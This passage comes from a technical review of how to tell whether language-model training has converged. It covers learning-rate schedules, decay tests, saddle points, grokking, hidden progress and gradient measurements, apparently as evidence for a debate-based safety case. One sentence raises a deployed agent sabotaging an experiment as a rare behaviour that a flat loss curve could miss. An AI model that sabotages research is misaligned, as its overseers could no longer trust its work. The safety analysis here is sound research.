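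Other evidence suggests that most useful progress happens along the flatter directions. *AMUSE* (2026) cites experiments in which updates confined to the few steepest directions did not lower the training loss, while updates confined to the remaining directions still worked. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) studies momentum, a common technique that carries part of each step into the next. When the river is very flat and turns slowly, momentum helps mainly by allowing a larger learning rate.

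The characteristic WSD loss curve can also be explained without a winding river. Belloni and colleagues discuss work by Schaipp and colleagues, who found that the theory of convex landscapes (roughly, single bowls) predicts a very similar curve without assuming anything special about language models. Li and colleagues reproduce the advantage of WSD in a regression problem whose landscape is a quadratic bowl. A bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others can behave much like a valley. In both explanations, part of the loss at a high learning rate is noise that a lower rate would remove, which is what matters for a convergence claim.

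Lowering the learning rate can also improve some predictions more than others. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented sentences that named residents of different cities. In some cities nearly everyone had the same name, and in others the names varied. Lowering the learning rate helped more in cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.39), while a constant rate worked slightly better for cities with predictable names. A drop in loss as the learning rate decays may therefore come largely from better probabilities for inherently uncertain words, with little gain in factual knowledge.

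### Schedules that end near zero

A low learning rate reduces noise in the loss, but it also slows progress in directions where the loss falls gradually. A schedule that ends near zero makes the updates so small that the loss curve flattens, whether or not the model is near a minimum.

The cosine schedule shows how strong this effect can be. Ignoring warmup, the learning rate a fraction u of the way through a run is ½(1 + cos πu) times its peak. The last tenth of the run therefore contributes only 0.16% of the sum of the learning rates over all steps. On a valley floor with a constant slope, it would contribute the same share of the run's progress along the floor, even if the floor continued downhill for a long way.

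*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares WSD and cosine learning rate schedules. With WSD, the loss improves much faster as soon as the learning rate starts to decay, while with cosine, the improvement slows down at the end of training. Someone who judged convergence by the last few percent of each curve could reach opposite conclusions about two models of similar quality. A cosine run is likely to end with a flat curve whether or not it has converged, so the flat ending is very weak evidence of convergence.

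Automatic schedules make the problem harder to spot, because they lower the learning rate in response to the loss. *SlotFlow* (Houba, Giarda and Speri, 2025) trained a network to work out how many overlapping waves a noisy signal contains, a problem that arises in gravitational-wave astronomy. The software halved the learning rate whenever the loss had not improved for about six epochs (passes through the training data), which happened at epochs 69, 114, 136 and 176. A separate rule ended the run at epoch 187, out of a possible 300.

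The loss, which can be negative here, fell from about −4 to −17 in the first 70 epochs, then to about −19 by epoch 175, where it stayed. Houba and colleagues call the last 12 epochs a "convergence plateau" and suggest that the model is close to its optimal capacity. But the plateau coincides almost exactly with the fourth cut to the learning rate, which left it at a sixteenth of its original value. Twelve epochs at that rate add up to less than one epoch at the original rate.

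The earlier learning rate cuts are also a reason for caution. The software had already detected a stall by epoch 69, when the loss was around −17, but the loss later fell by another 2. The final model may still have converged, and it performed well at its task, identifying the number of waves correctly in 99.85% of test signals. But the flat end of the curve adds little evidence of convergence, because the schedule would probably have flattened the curve even if the model had not converged.

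### Predicting the loss from the schedule

If the learning rate affects the loss in a regular way, a developer can in principle work out how much of a plateau the schedule explains. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, fit this formula for a model of fixed size:

L = L_0 + λ_S S^(−α) + λ_M M

Here S is the sum of the learning rates so far, M measures how the rate has been falling, and the remaining symbols are constants fitted to the data. Because the formula uses S instead of the number of steps, a thousand steps at a tiny learning rate add almost nothing to S. The researchers fitted the formula to cosine runs and used it to predict WSD runs, then did the reverse. For models with 50 to 500 million parameters, the average errors were between 0.23% and 0.80%.

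Li and colleagues derive a similar law for their regression problem. They also measure time by the accumulated learning rate, and they divide the reducible loss into three parts:

- an error that remains because the model is too small
- an error that shrinks as the model learns
- the noise left over from past steps, which fades at a rate that depends on how quickly the model "forgets" it

The last part explains why a cut in the learning rate doesn't immediately have its full effect on the loss. The researchers also used the law to fit and predict loss curves for language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters.

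Another approach is to fit a scaling law at a constant learning rate and then subtract a term for the decay. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) does this for models trained on text and images. The gain from decay depended on model size for text but hardly at all for image captions.

von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, found an even simpler pattern. Their models generate text by gradually cleaning up a noisy sequence. In tests with 25 and 85 million parameters, annealing (lowering the learning rate at the end) improved the loss by a steady 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of about 0.14 points either way. The same improvement held for their runs with 3 and 10 billion parameters, although they had to extrapolate what the loss would have been without annealing.

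An improvement of 2.45% is large compared with late progress in a long run. In the power-law example with a loss of 2.316 at step 100,000, it would be 0.057, more than five times the improvement over the last 10,000 steps. But the annealed and unannealed losses followed curves of the same shape. In this family, then, a high learning rate raised the loss without obscuring the trend, and a curve that was truly flat at a constant rate would probably have been flat after annealing too. In the toy valley, too, the average loss falls at the same pace as the floor, although noise can hide progress that is small relative to the fluctuations.

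Asymptotes fitted partway through a schedule are less trustworthy. Bu and colleagues propose a law in which the losses of different runs at the same fraction of their schedule follow a power law in compute, with the same exponent at every fraction but a different asymptote. An asymptote estimated from unfinished runs is therefore generally not the one that finished runs approach. Comparing the final losses of complete runs avoids this problem. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (2026) predicts that if developers scale the peak learning rate as 1/√T for a run of T steps, the gap between the final loss and its asymptote also shrinks as 1/√T, so halving the gap would require a run four times as long.

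Like the forecasts by Bu and colleagues, these laws are too inaccurate to confirm that a run has converged. They are more useful for showing that it hasn't, when the plateau matches what the law predicts for an unfinished run on that schedule.

Developers also have good reason to keep using schedules that make the raw curve hard to read. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) studies a simplified model in which the best schedule for hard tasks holds the learning rate at the highest stable value and then lowers it rapidly. This schedule keeps the loss higher than it needs to be for most of the run.

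### The learning-rate decay test

The natural way to find out whether noise is holding the loss up is to lower the learning rate and watch. In its simplest form, this learning-rate decay test needs a single checkpoint, but a second one makes it much more informative:

1. Save a checkpoint, A, on the plateau.
2. Train one copy of A at the current learning rate. Train another with the rate falling to a tenth or less, keeping the data and batch size the same.
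3. Compare their losses on the same held-out data.
4. Save a later checkpoint, B, from the copy still training at the original rate, and decay the learning rate from there in exactly the same way.
5. Compare the final losses of the two decayed copies.

The decay has to last long enough for the noise to fade. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, any length from 8% to 12% of the run gave similar results. But starting the decay just after a loss spike made the final loss 0.02 worse in one case. A tester who chose that moment could easily underestimate how much further the loss could fall.

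| Result | What it suggests | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls after decay, and B ends lower than A | Noise was holding up the loss, and the model was still making progress | How much progress remains |
| The loss falls after decay, but A and B end at the same level | The weights were bouncing around ground that is level or nearly so | Whether that ground is a local optimum, a saddle point or a very gentle slope |
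| The loss barely moves, and A and B end at the same level | Noise was contributing little, and the weights may be near a stationary point | The same, and whether the steps became too small to make progress |

Only the first result counts strongly against convergence. The third is the most favourable, but it is easy to overrate. In the earlier two-weight landscape, a model near the saddle point moves about 10% further away with each step at a learning rate of 0.1. Cutting the rate to 0.01 reduces this to 1%, so the test would prolong the stall and make the saddle point look more like an optimum. A long decay to zero has the same weakness as a cosine schedule, because the end of the curve will be flat whatever the landscape.

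The test also moves the model away from the point being tested. Belloni and colleagues found that the loss landscape around the weights became more sharply curved as the learning rate fell, in both their language model and their image classifier. The decayed copy had moved into a part of the valley too narrow for larger steps to follow. Gradient norms can also rise as the learning rate falls, so measuring the gradient instead doesn't straightforwardly show whether training has converged.

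Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, report a case where the loss barely moved. They trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on 8,000 noisy examples with five inputs each. A network that large could have fitted every example exactly, but after 8 million steps at a learning rate of 0.01 its training loss was still about 0.082. Other researchers had argued that networks fail to reach zero loss in such cases because a large learning rate makes the exact solutions unstable. If that were the whole explanation, a smaller learning rate should have let the loss fall much further.

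Boursier and Flammarion restarted training from the final weights and cut the learning rate by 15% every 50,000 steps. After 4 million more steps the rate was about a millionth of its original value, and the loss had settled just above 0.0815. They concluded that the network had reached a true stationary point that wasn't the global optimum.

The learning rates in the second run add up to about 333,000 steps at the original rate, or 4% of the first run, and 96% of that came in the first million steps. The network could move very little in the remaining 3 million steps, so the flat loss there is not evidence of convergence. The small total drop in loss is better evidence, because the loss fell by only about 0.6% even though the network moved for long enough to remove any noise in the steep directions.

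Two further results support their conclusion. A network trained from scratch at a learning rate of 0.001 reached essentially the same solution. Boursier and Flammarion also proved, under somewhat stricter assumptions, that with enough data such networks converge to a simple solution and never go on to fit the noise. No comparable theorem exists for language models, so the same result in a decay test would be weaker evidence that one had reached a stationary point.

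## Plateaus that end and behaviour that changes at constant loss

Even when neither noise nor the learning-rate schedule explains a plateau, the loss may be about to fall. The model may be stalled near a saddle point, as in the two-weight example. The model's behaviour can also keep changing after the loss has stopped falling.

### How long a saddle point can hold a model

Suppose a model is a small distance x0 from a saddle point, along a direction in which the ground curves downwards. If the curvature in that direction is −|λ|, the loss near the saddle is a constant minus ½|λ|x², and the gradient is −|λ|x. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent gives:

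x_new = (1 + η|λ|)x

The distance grows by the same factor at every step, so after t steps it is x0(1 + η|λ|)^t. Let d be the distance at which the fall in loss becomes visible. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the escape time, since ln(1 + η|λ|) is very close to η|λ| when η|λ| is small:

escape time ≈ ln(d/x0) / (η|λ|)

With η = 0.01, |λ| = 0.01, x0 = 0.000001 and d = 1, the plateau lasts about 138,000 steps. The loss has fallen by only 0.000000005 halfway through and by 0.00005 at step 115,000. It falls by another 0.005 in the remaining 23,000 steps, so 99% of the drop comes in the last sixth of the plateau.

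The length of the plateau depends much less on the starting distance from the saddle than on the curvature and the learning rate. Starting ten times closer adds 23,000 steps, but halving either the curvature or the learning rate doubles the plateau's length.

Gradient noise can shorten the plateau by pushing the model off the saddle. In this example, the plateau typically lasts about 73,000 steps if the noise in the downhill direction has a standard deviation of 0.001, and about 5,500 steps if the standard deviation is 1.

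Without noise, gradient descent can take a very long time to pass a series of saddle points. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) constructs landscapes in which each saddle delays plain gradient descent longer than the last by a fixed factor, while adding small random perturbations makes every escape take about the same time. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (2020) shows that the delays grow because, while the model is stuck at one saddle, it settles closer and closer to the centre line of the next, so x0 is smaller there. If the loss is twice as steep in the settling direction as in the escaping direction, each plateau lasts at least twice as long as the one before. On such a landscape, waiting as long as the previous plateau lasted would never be enough to show that training had converged.

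These landscapes are artificial, and SGD always has some noise. But noise helps less near the saddle point at zero weights, where many networks start. When all the weights are close to zero, the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the tiny weights of the other layers, which shrinks the noise along with the signal.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long this first plateau lasts. Suppose r of the layers start with weights of size ε and the rest start at ordinary size. If the small layers grow together, their common size x grows at a rate proportional to x^(r−1), because each layer's gradient contains the other r − 1. The escape time then depends on r:

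| Small layers | Escape time | Effect of making ε ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | Does not depend on ε | None |
| r = 2 | Proportional to ln(1/ε) | Adds a fixed amount |
| r = 3 or more | Proportional to 1/ε^(r−2) | Multiplies the wait by 10 for r = 3 and by 100 for r = 4 |

In every case, the wait is also inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between inputs and targets, so a weaker pattern takes longer to learn. The logarithmic formula derived above corresponds to r = 2. With three or more small layers, the saddle may have no downward curvature, so even measuring the curvature directly could fail to reveal a direction that lowers the loss. The theory covers fully connected networks trained in very small steps on squared error, and the researchers' experiments agree closely with it. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic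 networks* (2026) finds exponential growth away from the plateau in another simple type of network, trained on new data at every step.

A single run can contain several such escapes. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes runs with small initial weights in which the loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops as the network moves from one saddle to the next, becoming more complex each time. Researchers have proved that this happens in linear networks and some two-layer ones, but not yet over the whole training of deeper networks. In the simplified model in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), the network learns common features first, and each plateau is the delay before it learns the next feature. If real training works similarly, the skills learned last will be those that few training examples require.

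### What happens during a plateau

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines what changes inside small transformers while the loss stays flat. In the main task, the model receives 16 random numbers and must copy the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Gopalani and Hu trained a one-layer transformer on 256 new sequences per step at a constant learning rate, so neither repeated data nor a learning-rate schedule could have caused the plateau. The loss barely moved between about steps 50 and 150, then dropped suddenly as the model solved the task.

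During the plateau, the models had usually learned an easy part of the task:

| Task | Partial solution during the plateau |
|---|---|
| Sums of neighbouring pairs | The first output, which is a copy of the first input |
| Running totals | The first output, again a copy |
| Rearranging a list in a given order | The right items in the wrong order |
| Adding numbers of up to four digits | The leading digit of the answer, which is 0 or 1 |
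| Counting how often each item occurs | Almost pure repetition |

Copying and reversing a list produced only very brief plateaus.

The main bottleneck was attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. In the main task, each output depends on only one or two inputs, so Gopalani and Hu could calculate the share of attention on those inputs. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and was already rising while the loss was flat.

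They then tested whether slow progress in attention caused the delay. Multiplying the attention on the right inputs by 10 from the start made training converge sooner, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When they fixed the attention in its final form and trained the rest of the network from scratch, there was no significant plateau. Fixing other parts this way made little difference.

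During the plateau, the model also repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. Its internal representations of different positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction). Both effects faded as attention improved. In the running-totals task, where the correct answers never contain the same number twice in a row, the model instead kept reusing a few numbers.

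Reading a few outputs at this stage would show that training hadn't finished, even though the loss curve looked flat. But such a spot check wouldn't catch every plateau. In the rearrangement task, the repetition had subsided by step 100, and the model then produced the right items in the wrong order. Those outputs look reasonable until someone compares them with the correct answers.

Gopalani and Hu found the same symptoms early in the training of real language models. They gave 100 science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and had each model generate eight tokens. The average similarity between internal representations was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were just one repeated token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at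 step 150 to 0.43 by step 600.

So large models go through a similar degenerate phase, but it ends very early in pretraining. The researchers measured only the symptoms in these models, not a plateau in the loss. Their results give no reason to expect that a plateau late in training would be as easy to spot from the outputs.

### Hidden progress and grokking

Researchers already knew that a network can make progress that its loss doesn't show. Gopalani and Hu cite 2022 work by Barak and colleagues on learning parities. The network is given a string of bits and must predict whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. Its accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then rises quickly. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient steadily strengthens the weights for the relevant positions during the wait, so the network isn't searching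 at random.

Power and colleagues described a related effect called grokking in the same year. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts, they trained small networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks' training loss soon fell almost to zero, but their accuracy on unseen problems was no better than chance. After many more passes through the same data, they suddenly began to answer the unseen problems perfectly. The effect depended on the variety of the data and on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

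Grokking is the clearest known case of a model's behaviour changing long after its training loss has settled. But it involves many passes through a small, fixed data set, while most language-model pretraining uses each text about once. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that in large-scale training, test performance normally follows training performance closely. It also reports that grokking looks sudden partly because of the choice of metric. Accuracy jumps when the right answer becomes more probable than the alternatives, even if its probability has been rising gradually, so the change can look much less abrupt in the test loss.

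### Delayed learning in language models

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, produced a long plateau under conditions closer to ordinary pretraining. They trained a 44-million-parameter language model on invented biographies that gave each person's birthdate, birthplace, university and other details in varied wording. The model quickly learned which details were common overall. Its loss on personal details then stayed at the level an ideal model would reach with no information about specific individuals, until it began to learn which details belonged to whom. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data.

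Attention was again developing while the loss was flat. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model from scratch but gave it the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model's loss did not plateau.

They consider two explanations for the delay. The model may be at a saddle point, or it may need to be trained on several biographies of the same person before it can learn that a detail belongs to that person. They favour the second, because doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears. However, the escape-time formula would predict the same pattern if doubling the number of people also halved the curvature, so the length of the plateau isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

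The researchers could recognise this plateau because they had created the data and could calculate the loss of a model with no knowledge of the individuals. Developers of ordinary language models have no such baseline. Reading a few outputs might not help much either, since a model on this plateau would presumably write fluent biographies with plausible but wrong birthdates.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed learning in ten pretraining checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model, in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* They identified groups of training texts on which the loss had become low and stable, and matched each group with similar benchmark questions. Accuracy on the questions rose only after the loss on the matching texts had flattened, and the delay was longer for texts that the model had taken longer to learn. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many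 subnetworks, called experts, and the routes for different texts also kept changing, becoming more similar over time.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The analysis focused on benchmark questions that the model consistently answered correctly by the end of pretraining, so accuracy on them had to rise at some point. The loss that flattened was also measured only on selected texts, and the overall loss may not have flattened. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the gains.

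Muckatira and colleagues used a more controlled design on much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted a pair as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They then separated the pairs whose key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase had not.

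For five of the six grammatical patterns in the final test, the 60-million-parameter model generally reached 80% accuracy on the familiar phrases between 100 and 900 steps before it did on the unfamiliar ones. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce this lag. The researchers had selected the six patterns from 67, partly because the models learned them within the first 2,000 steps. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout, without a plateau, which shows that it does not indicate when a particular ability starts to generalise.

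### How behaviour can change while the loss stays the same

Many settings of the weights can be equally good at the training task. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, one for each of two features, and its answer is the sum of the weights for the features present. In training, the features always appear together and the correct answer is always 1. The loss is (x + y − 1)², so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 is optimal. But if a new input has only the first feature, the model's answer is x, which could be any number.

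Weight decay can move the model along this line of optimal weights. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, the difference between x and y shrinks by 0.1% per step. If the model starts at x = 1 and y = 0, its output for the new input falls from 1 to about 0.51 over 3,000 steps, while its training loss stays below 0.001.

The experiments on convolutional networks showed that the weights of real networks also keep moving after performance has levelled off. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, had earlier found the same in networks that recognise handwritten digits, but warned that it might not hold for harder tasks on which a network can't reach zero loss. Movement alone doesn't prove that anything important about the model has changed.

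In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained language models until their loss was close to that minimum. They then tested the models' internal representations on other tasks, mostly by training a simple classifier on them, and found that accuracy kept rising after the loss had converged.

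In another test, the researchers trained two 235-million-parameter models to almost the same loss, 3.204 and 3.206, when the minimum was 3.196. They gave the second model an extra objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks. It scored 83.1% on one such task, while the normally trained model scored 89.9%.

Liu and colleagues also explain why the weights drift in a particular direction. Because text is never fully predictable, batch noise keeps the weights jittering even at the optimum. The researchers prove that with plain SGD, under some assumptions about the loss surface, this jitter slowly moves the model along the set of optimal weights to places where the surface is flatter. Their experiments used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). As the surface became flatter, accuracy on other tasks improved by 1.6% with one kind of text and 4.0% with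 another.

This drift is slow. It takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η², where η is the learning rate, while ordinary descent takes a number proportional to 1/η. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore makes the drift 100 times slower, so a model may appear to have settled only because its learning-rate schedule has nearly stopped the drift.

At the exact optimum, all of these models would give the same probabilities on text like their training data, so no spot check on such text could distinguish them. The differences would appear on unfamiliar inputs or after further training. Both could undermine the debate safety case sketch, since the deployed agent will face new research problems and continue training during deployment.

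Larger models can also differ greatly at almost the same loss. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two 3-billion-parameter language models with the same settings but different optimisers. One used AdamW, a standard choice, and the other used Nexus, a modified version of AdamW that favours updates that help with several data sources at once.

| Measure | AdamW | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
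| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44% | 59% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 32% | 40% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 43% | 47% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% | 38% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 29.6% |
| Average of eight benchmarks | 37.1% | 40.3% |

A difference of 0.004 in loss is no larger than the variation a change of random seed can cause, so nobody could have predicted a 15-point gap in school mathematics from it. The gap is much smaller when measured as loss on the GSM8K answers, which fell only from 1.259 to 1.227. The effect was also weaker for the two 1-billion-parameter models, which both had a pretraining loss of 1.826 and had average scores of 21.9% and 23.6%.

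A model with a higher pretraining loss is sometimes the better starting point for fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on the compute-optimal amount of data, a weight decay of 0.6 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning. With seven times as much data, 0.1 was best for pretraining loss and 0.3 was best after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for learning rate schedules. Models whose learning rate had decayed to zero generally had a lower validation loss, but models with little or no decay often did as well or better after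 fine-tuning.

These comparisons on real text are all between separate runs. They show that models with equal loss can behave differently, but not that a single model's behaviour would drift if its training continued. The direct evidence of such drift comes from artificial text and small tasks. Liu and colleagues considered it too expensive to train a model on real text to the minimum possible loss.

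### From small tasks to large models

A large language model learns many things at once, so its overall loss is less likely to plateau for a long time and then suddenly drop. If the model learns each skill abruptly but at a different time, the separate drops in loss can average into a smooth curve, as happens when it learns individual tokens in steps.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed a way to find these hidden jumps. They trained a 9-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers and tracked its loss on each output digit. They split each change in that loss among different directions in weight space, then grouped the digits whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

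In one group, 97% of the digits required carrying a 1. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves produced no group in which that share exceeded 51%. In 35.5% of the groups, the sudden change came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. The ordinary loss curves showed no such late changes. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method also found sudden changes linked to particular grammatical constructions while the loss curve was smooth.

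Learning a single skill may barely change the average loss. If a behaviour involved one token in 10,000, and learning it lowered the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss would fall by only 0.0002, a twentieth of the difference between the two models in the *Nexus* comparison. A developer could see nothing unusual in the loss curve while the behaviour appeared.

The results from small tasks give little reason to expect a large drop in overall loss late in large-scale pretraining. They give much more reason to doubt that a flat loss curve means that a particular behaviour has stopped changing, especially a rare one such as sabotaging an experiment when an opportunity arises. Debate training on a narrow range of questions may be more like the small tasks, because a single new skill could affect most of the model's outputs.

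Measures of hidden progress could reveal some changes that the loss doesn't show, but they are hard to use without knowing what to look for. Gopalani and Hu could track attention only because they knew which inputs each output depended on. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of skills in advance, but it requires frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, and they have tried it only on small models. The routing measures from the OLMoE study take little compute but apply only to mixture-of-experts models. Developers can more easily track a separate loss or accuracy for each behaviour that their safety argument depends on, although this won't reveal changes in behaviours that nobody thought to measure.

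## Measuring the gradient and the curvature directly

The loss curve and the model's behaviour are indirect evidence of whether the weights have reached a local minimum of the loss. Developers can also measure the gradient and curvature of the loss at a checkpoint. At a local minimum, the gradient must be zero and the loss must not curve downwards in any direction.

### The textbook test and its cost

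The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. If the gradient is zero and every eigenvalue is positive, the point is a local optimum, while a single negative eigenvalue rules that out. In the two-weight landscape with two hollows, the curvature is 2 from east to west and 3y² − 1 from north to south. The north-south curvature is −1 at the saddle point in the centre and 2 in each hollow.

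If some eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero, the curvature may not show whether a point is a local optimum. The functions x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ have the same gradient and the same Hessian at the origin, but only the first has a local optimum there. Large networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero, so measuring the curvature can show that a point is not a local optimum but will rarely prove that it is one.

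The gradient is much cheaper to measure than the Hessian, but random error makes it look longer than it is. Let G be the length, or norm, of the true gradient, and let σ² be the total variance of the gradients of single examples around it. A sample of B examples then gives, on average:

squared norm of the estimate = G² + σ²/B

With G = 0.1, σ = 10 and a batch of 1,000 examples, the estimated norm is about 0.33, and it would still be about 0.32 if G were zero. The gradient norm that training software logs for each batch is therefore a poor test of whether the true gradient is zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, measured this error for an image classifier. As they enlarged the sample from hundreds of images to more than 100,000, the estimated norm fell from 2.68 to 0.70 and levelled off.

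The Hessian of a large network is too big to write out, since a billion weights would give it 10^18 entries. But software can multiply it by a vector with a few times the computation needed for a gradient. Power iteration starts with a random vector and repeats this multiplication until the result points mostly along the direction of greatest curvature.

The test for a local optimum needs the most negative curvature, which is harder to find. Suppose the steepest upward curvature is 200 and one direction has a curvature of −0.01, as in the saddle that held a model for 138,000 steps. An engineer can subtract the Hessian from 200 times the identity matrix, which gives the downward direction the largest value, 200.01, but gives directions with no curvature a value of 200. Each multiplication by the new matrix therefore amplifies the downward direction only 0.005% more than the flat ones. With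 a billion weights, the downward direction takes about 200,000 multiplications to stand out. The Lanczos method, which makes better use of each multiplication, would need roughly 800 in ideal conditions. In practice, sampling error makes the measurement harder, and Zhang and colleagues found that their estimates of even the steepest curvature on ImageNet varied too much to support many conclusions.

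### Training that levels off away from a stationary point

Zhang and colleagues used these measurements to test whether training reaches a stationary point. They trained ResNet-101, a deep image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, dividing the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch stage, the loss levelled off but the gradient norm stayed roughly constant.

They then checked whether the learning rate was too high or the run too short. Constant rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 all left the gradient well above zero, and the smaller rates gave larger gradients. A 300-epoch run at 0.01 made no clear progress after about the first 50 epochs, and its gradient norm still did not fall. They found the same pattern in Transformer-XL, a language model, trained on Wikipedia articles.

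In *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) extended the comparison to other models and optimisers. They estimated the gradient from the full data set for images and from large samples for text.

| Training task | Gradient norm during training | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 on ImageNet | Roughly level | Zhang and colleagues |
| Transformer-XL on Wikipedia text | Did not approach zero | Zhang and colleagues |
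| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Rose | Tran and colleagues |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on mixed text | Hardly fell | Tran and colleagues |
| BERT (110 million parameters) on web text | Fell with AdamW | Tran and colleagues |
| ResNets on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection | Fell | Both |

CIFAR-10 matches the textbook picture because the networks can fit its training images almost perfectly. As the usual classification loss approaches zero, the gradient has to approach zero too. Language models cannot reach that state on ordinary text because the next word is not fully predictable.

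A non-zero true gradient proves that a checkpoint isn't at a local optimum, but it doesn't show how much better the model could be. If the gradient has norm G and the curvature along it is λ, the best step in that direction lowers the loss by G²/(2λ). When G is 0.1, that step lowers the loss by 0.000025 if λ is 200, but by 0.5 if λ is 0.01. So the same gradient norm can come from a model that is bouncing between steep valley walls with almost nothing left to gain, or from one that has barely begun to descend a long slope.

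### Weights that settle only as a distribution

At the noise floor of the one-weight bowl, the average squared gradient is about ηλs²/2, where η is the learning rate, λ is the curvature and s² is the variance of the gradient noise. A smaller learning rate should therefore shrink the average squared gradient, but in the ImageNet runs it didn't. One possible explanation, suggested by a rough general version of the formula, is that the curvature and the noise both grew as the learning rate fell, which cancelled the reduction.

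Zhang and colleagues propose a different definition of convergence for such runs, based on an invariant measure. This is a probability distribution over the weights that stays the same after a training step. Individual weights still move, but the expected value of the loss, or of any other continuous function of the weights, no longer changes.

They illustrate this with plain gradient descent on the function 100 sin(x) sin(y). At a learning rate of 0.01, the weights quickly reach a stationary point. At 0.04, they end up cycling among a few points. The average loss over time converges in both cases, but at the higher rate the average gradient norm settles well above zero.

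For networks trained with weight decay, under some conditions on the starting weights, Zhang and colleagues prove that the average change in loss per step tends to zero as the run gets longer. The main reason is that the changes over n steps add up to the difference between the first loss and the last, so if the loss stays bounded, their average must shrink. This is a problem for the debate safety case sketch, because diminishing returns, averaged over a whole run, follow from bounded loss alone. The researchers say that their theorem does not address whether the loss is locally or globally optimal. In general dynamical systems, the average loss need not even approach a fixed limit, although nobody has shown that this happens with gradient descent on a real network.

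When the researchers averaged the ImageNet loss over each epoch as the weights changed, the curve was much smoother than when they calculated the loss at the epoch's final weights. This matters in practice because developers deploy a single checkpoint. If only the distribution of the weights has settled, that checkpoint is one draw from the distribution, and evidence about the average may not apply to it.

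*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) recommends studying the learned function instead of the weights. Two runs with different starting points may never share a distribution of weights, but some statistics of what they have learned can agree. For a safety argument, this is a reason to measure the relevant behaviour at several late checkpoints rather than try to show that the weights have stopped changing.

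### Why gradient norms can rise late in training

Some changes in gradient norms have little to do with distance from an optimum. Most large networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. Doubling all the weights just before such a layer leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, because each weight must then move twice as far to have the same effect.

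Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, shows how this interacts with weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. Let W be the norm of a layer's weights, g the norm of its batch gradient and c the strength of the weight decay. At each step, decay reduces W² by about 2cηW². The gradient is at right angles to the weights, so the gradient step increases W² by η²g². The two effects balance when:

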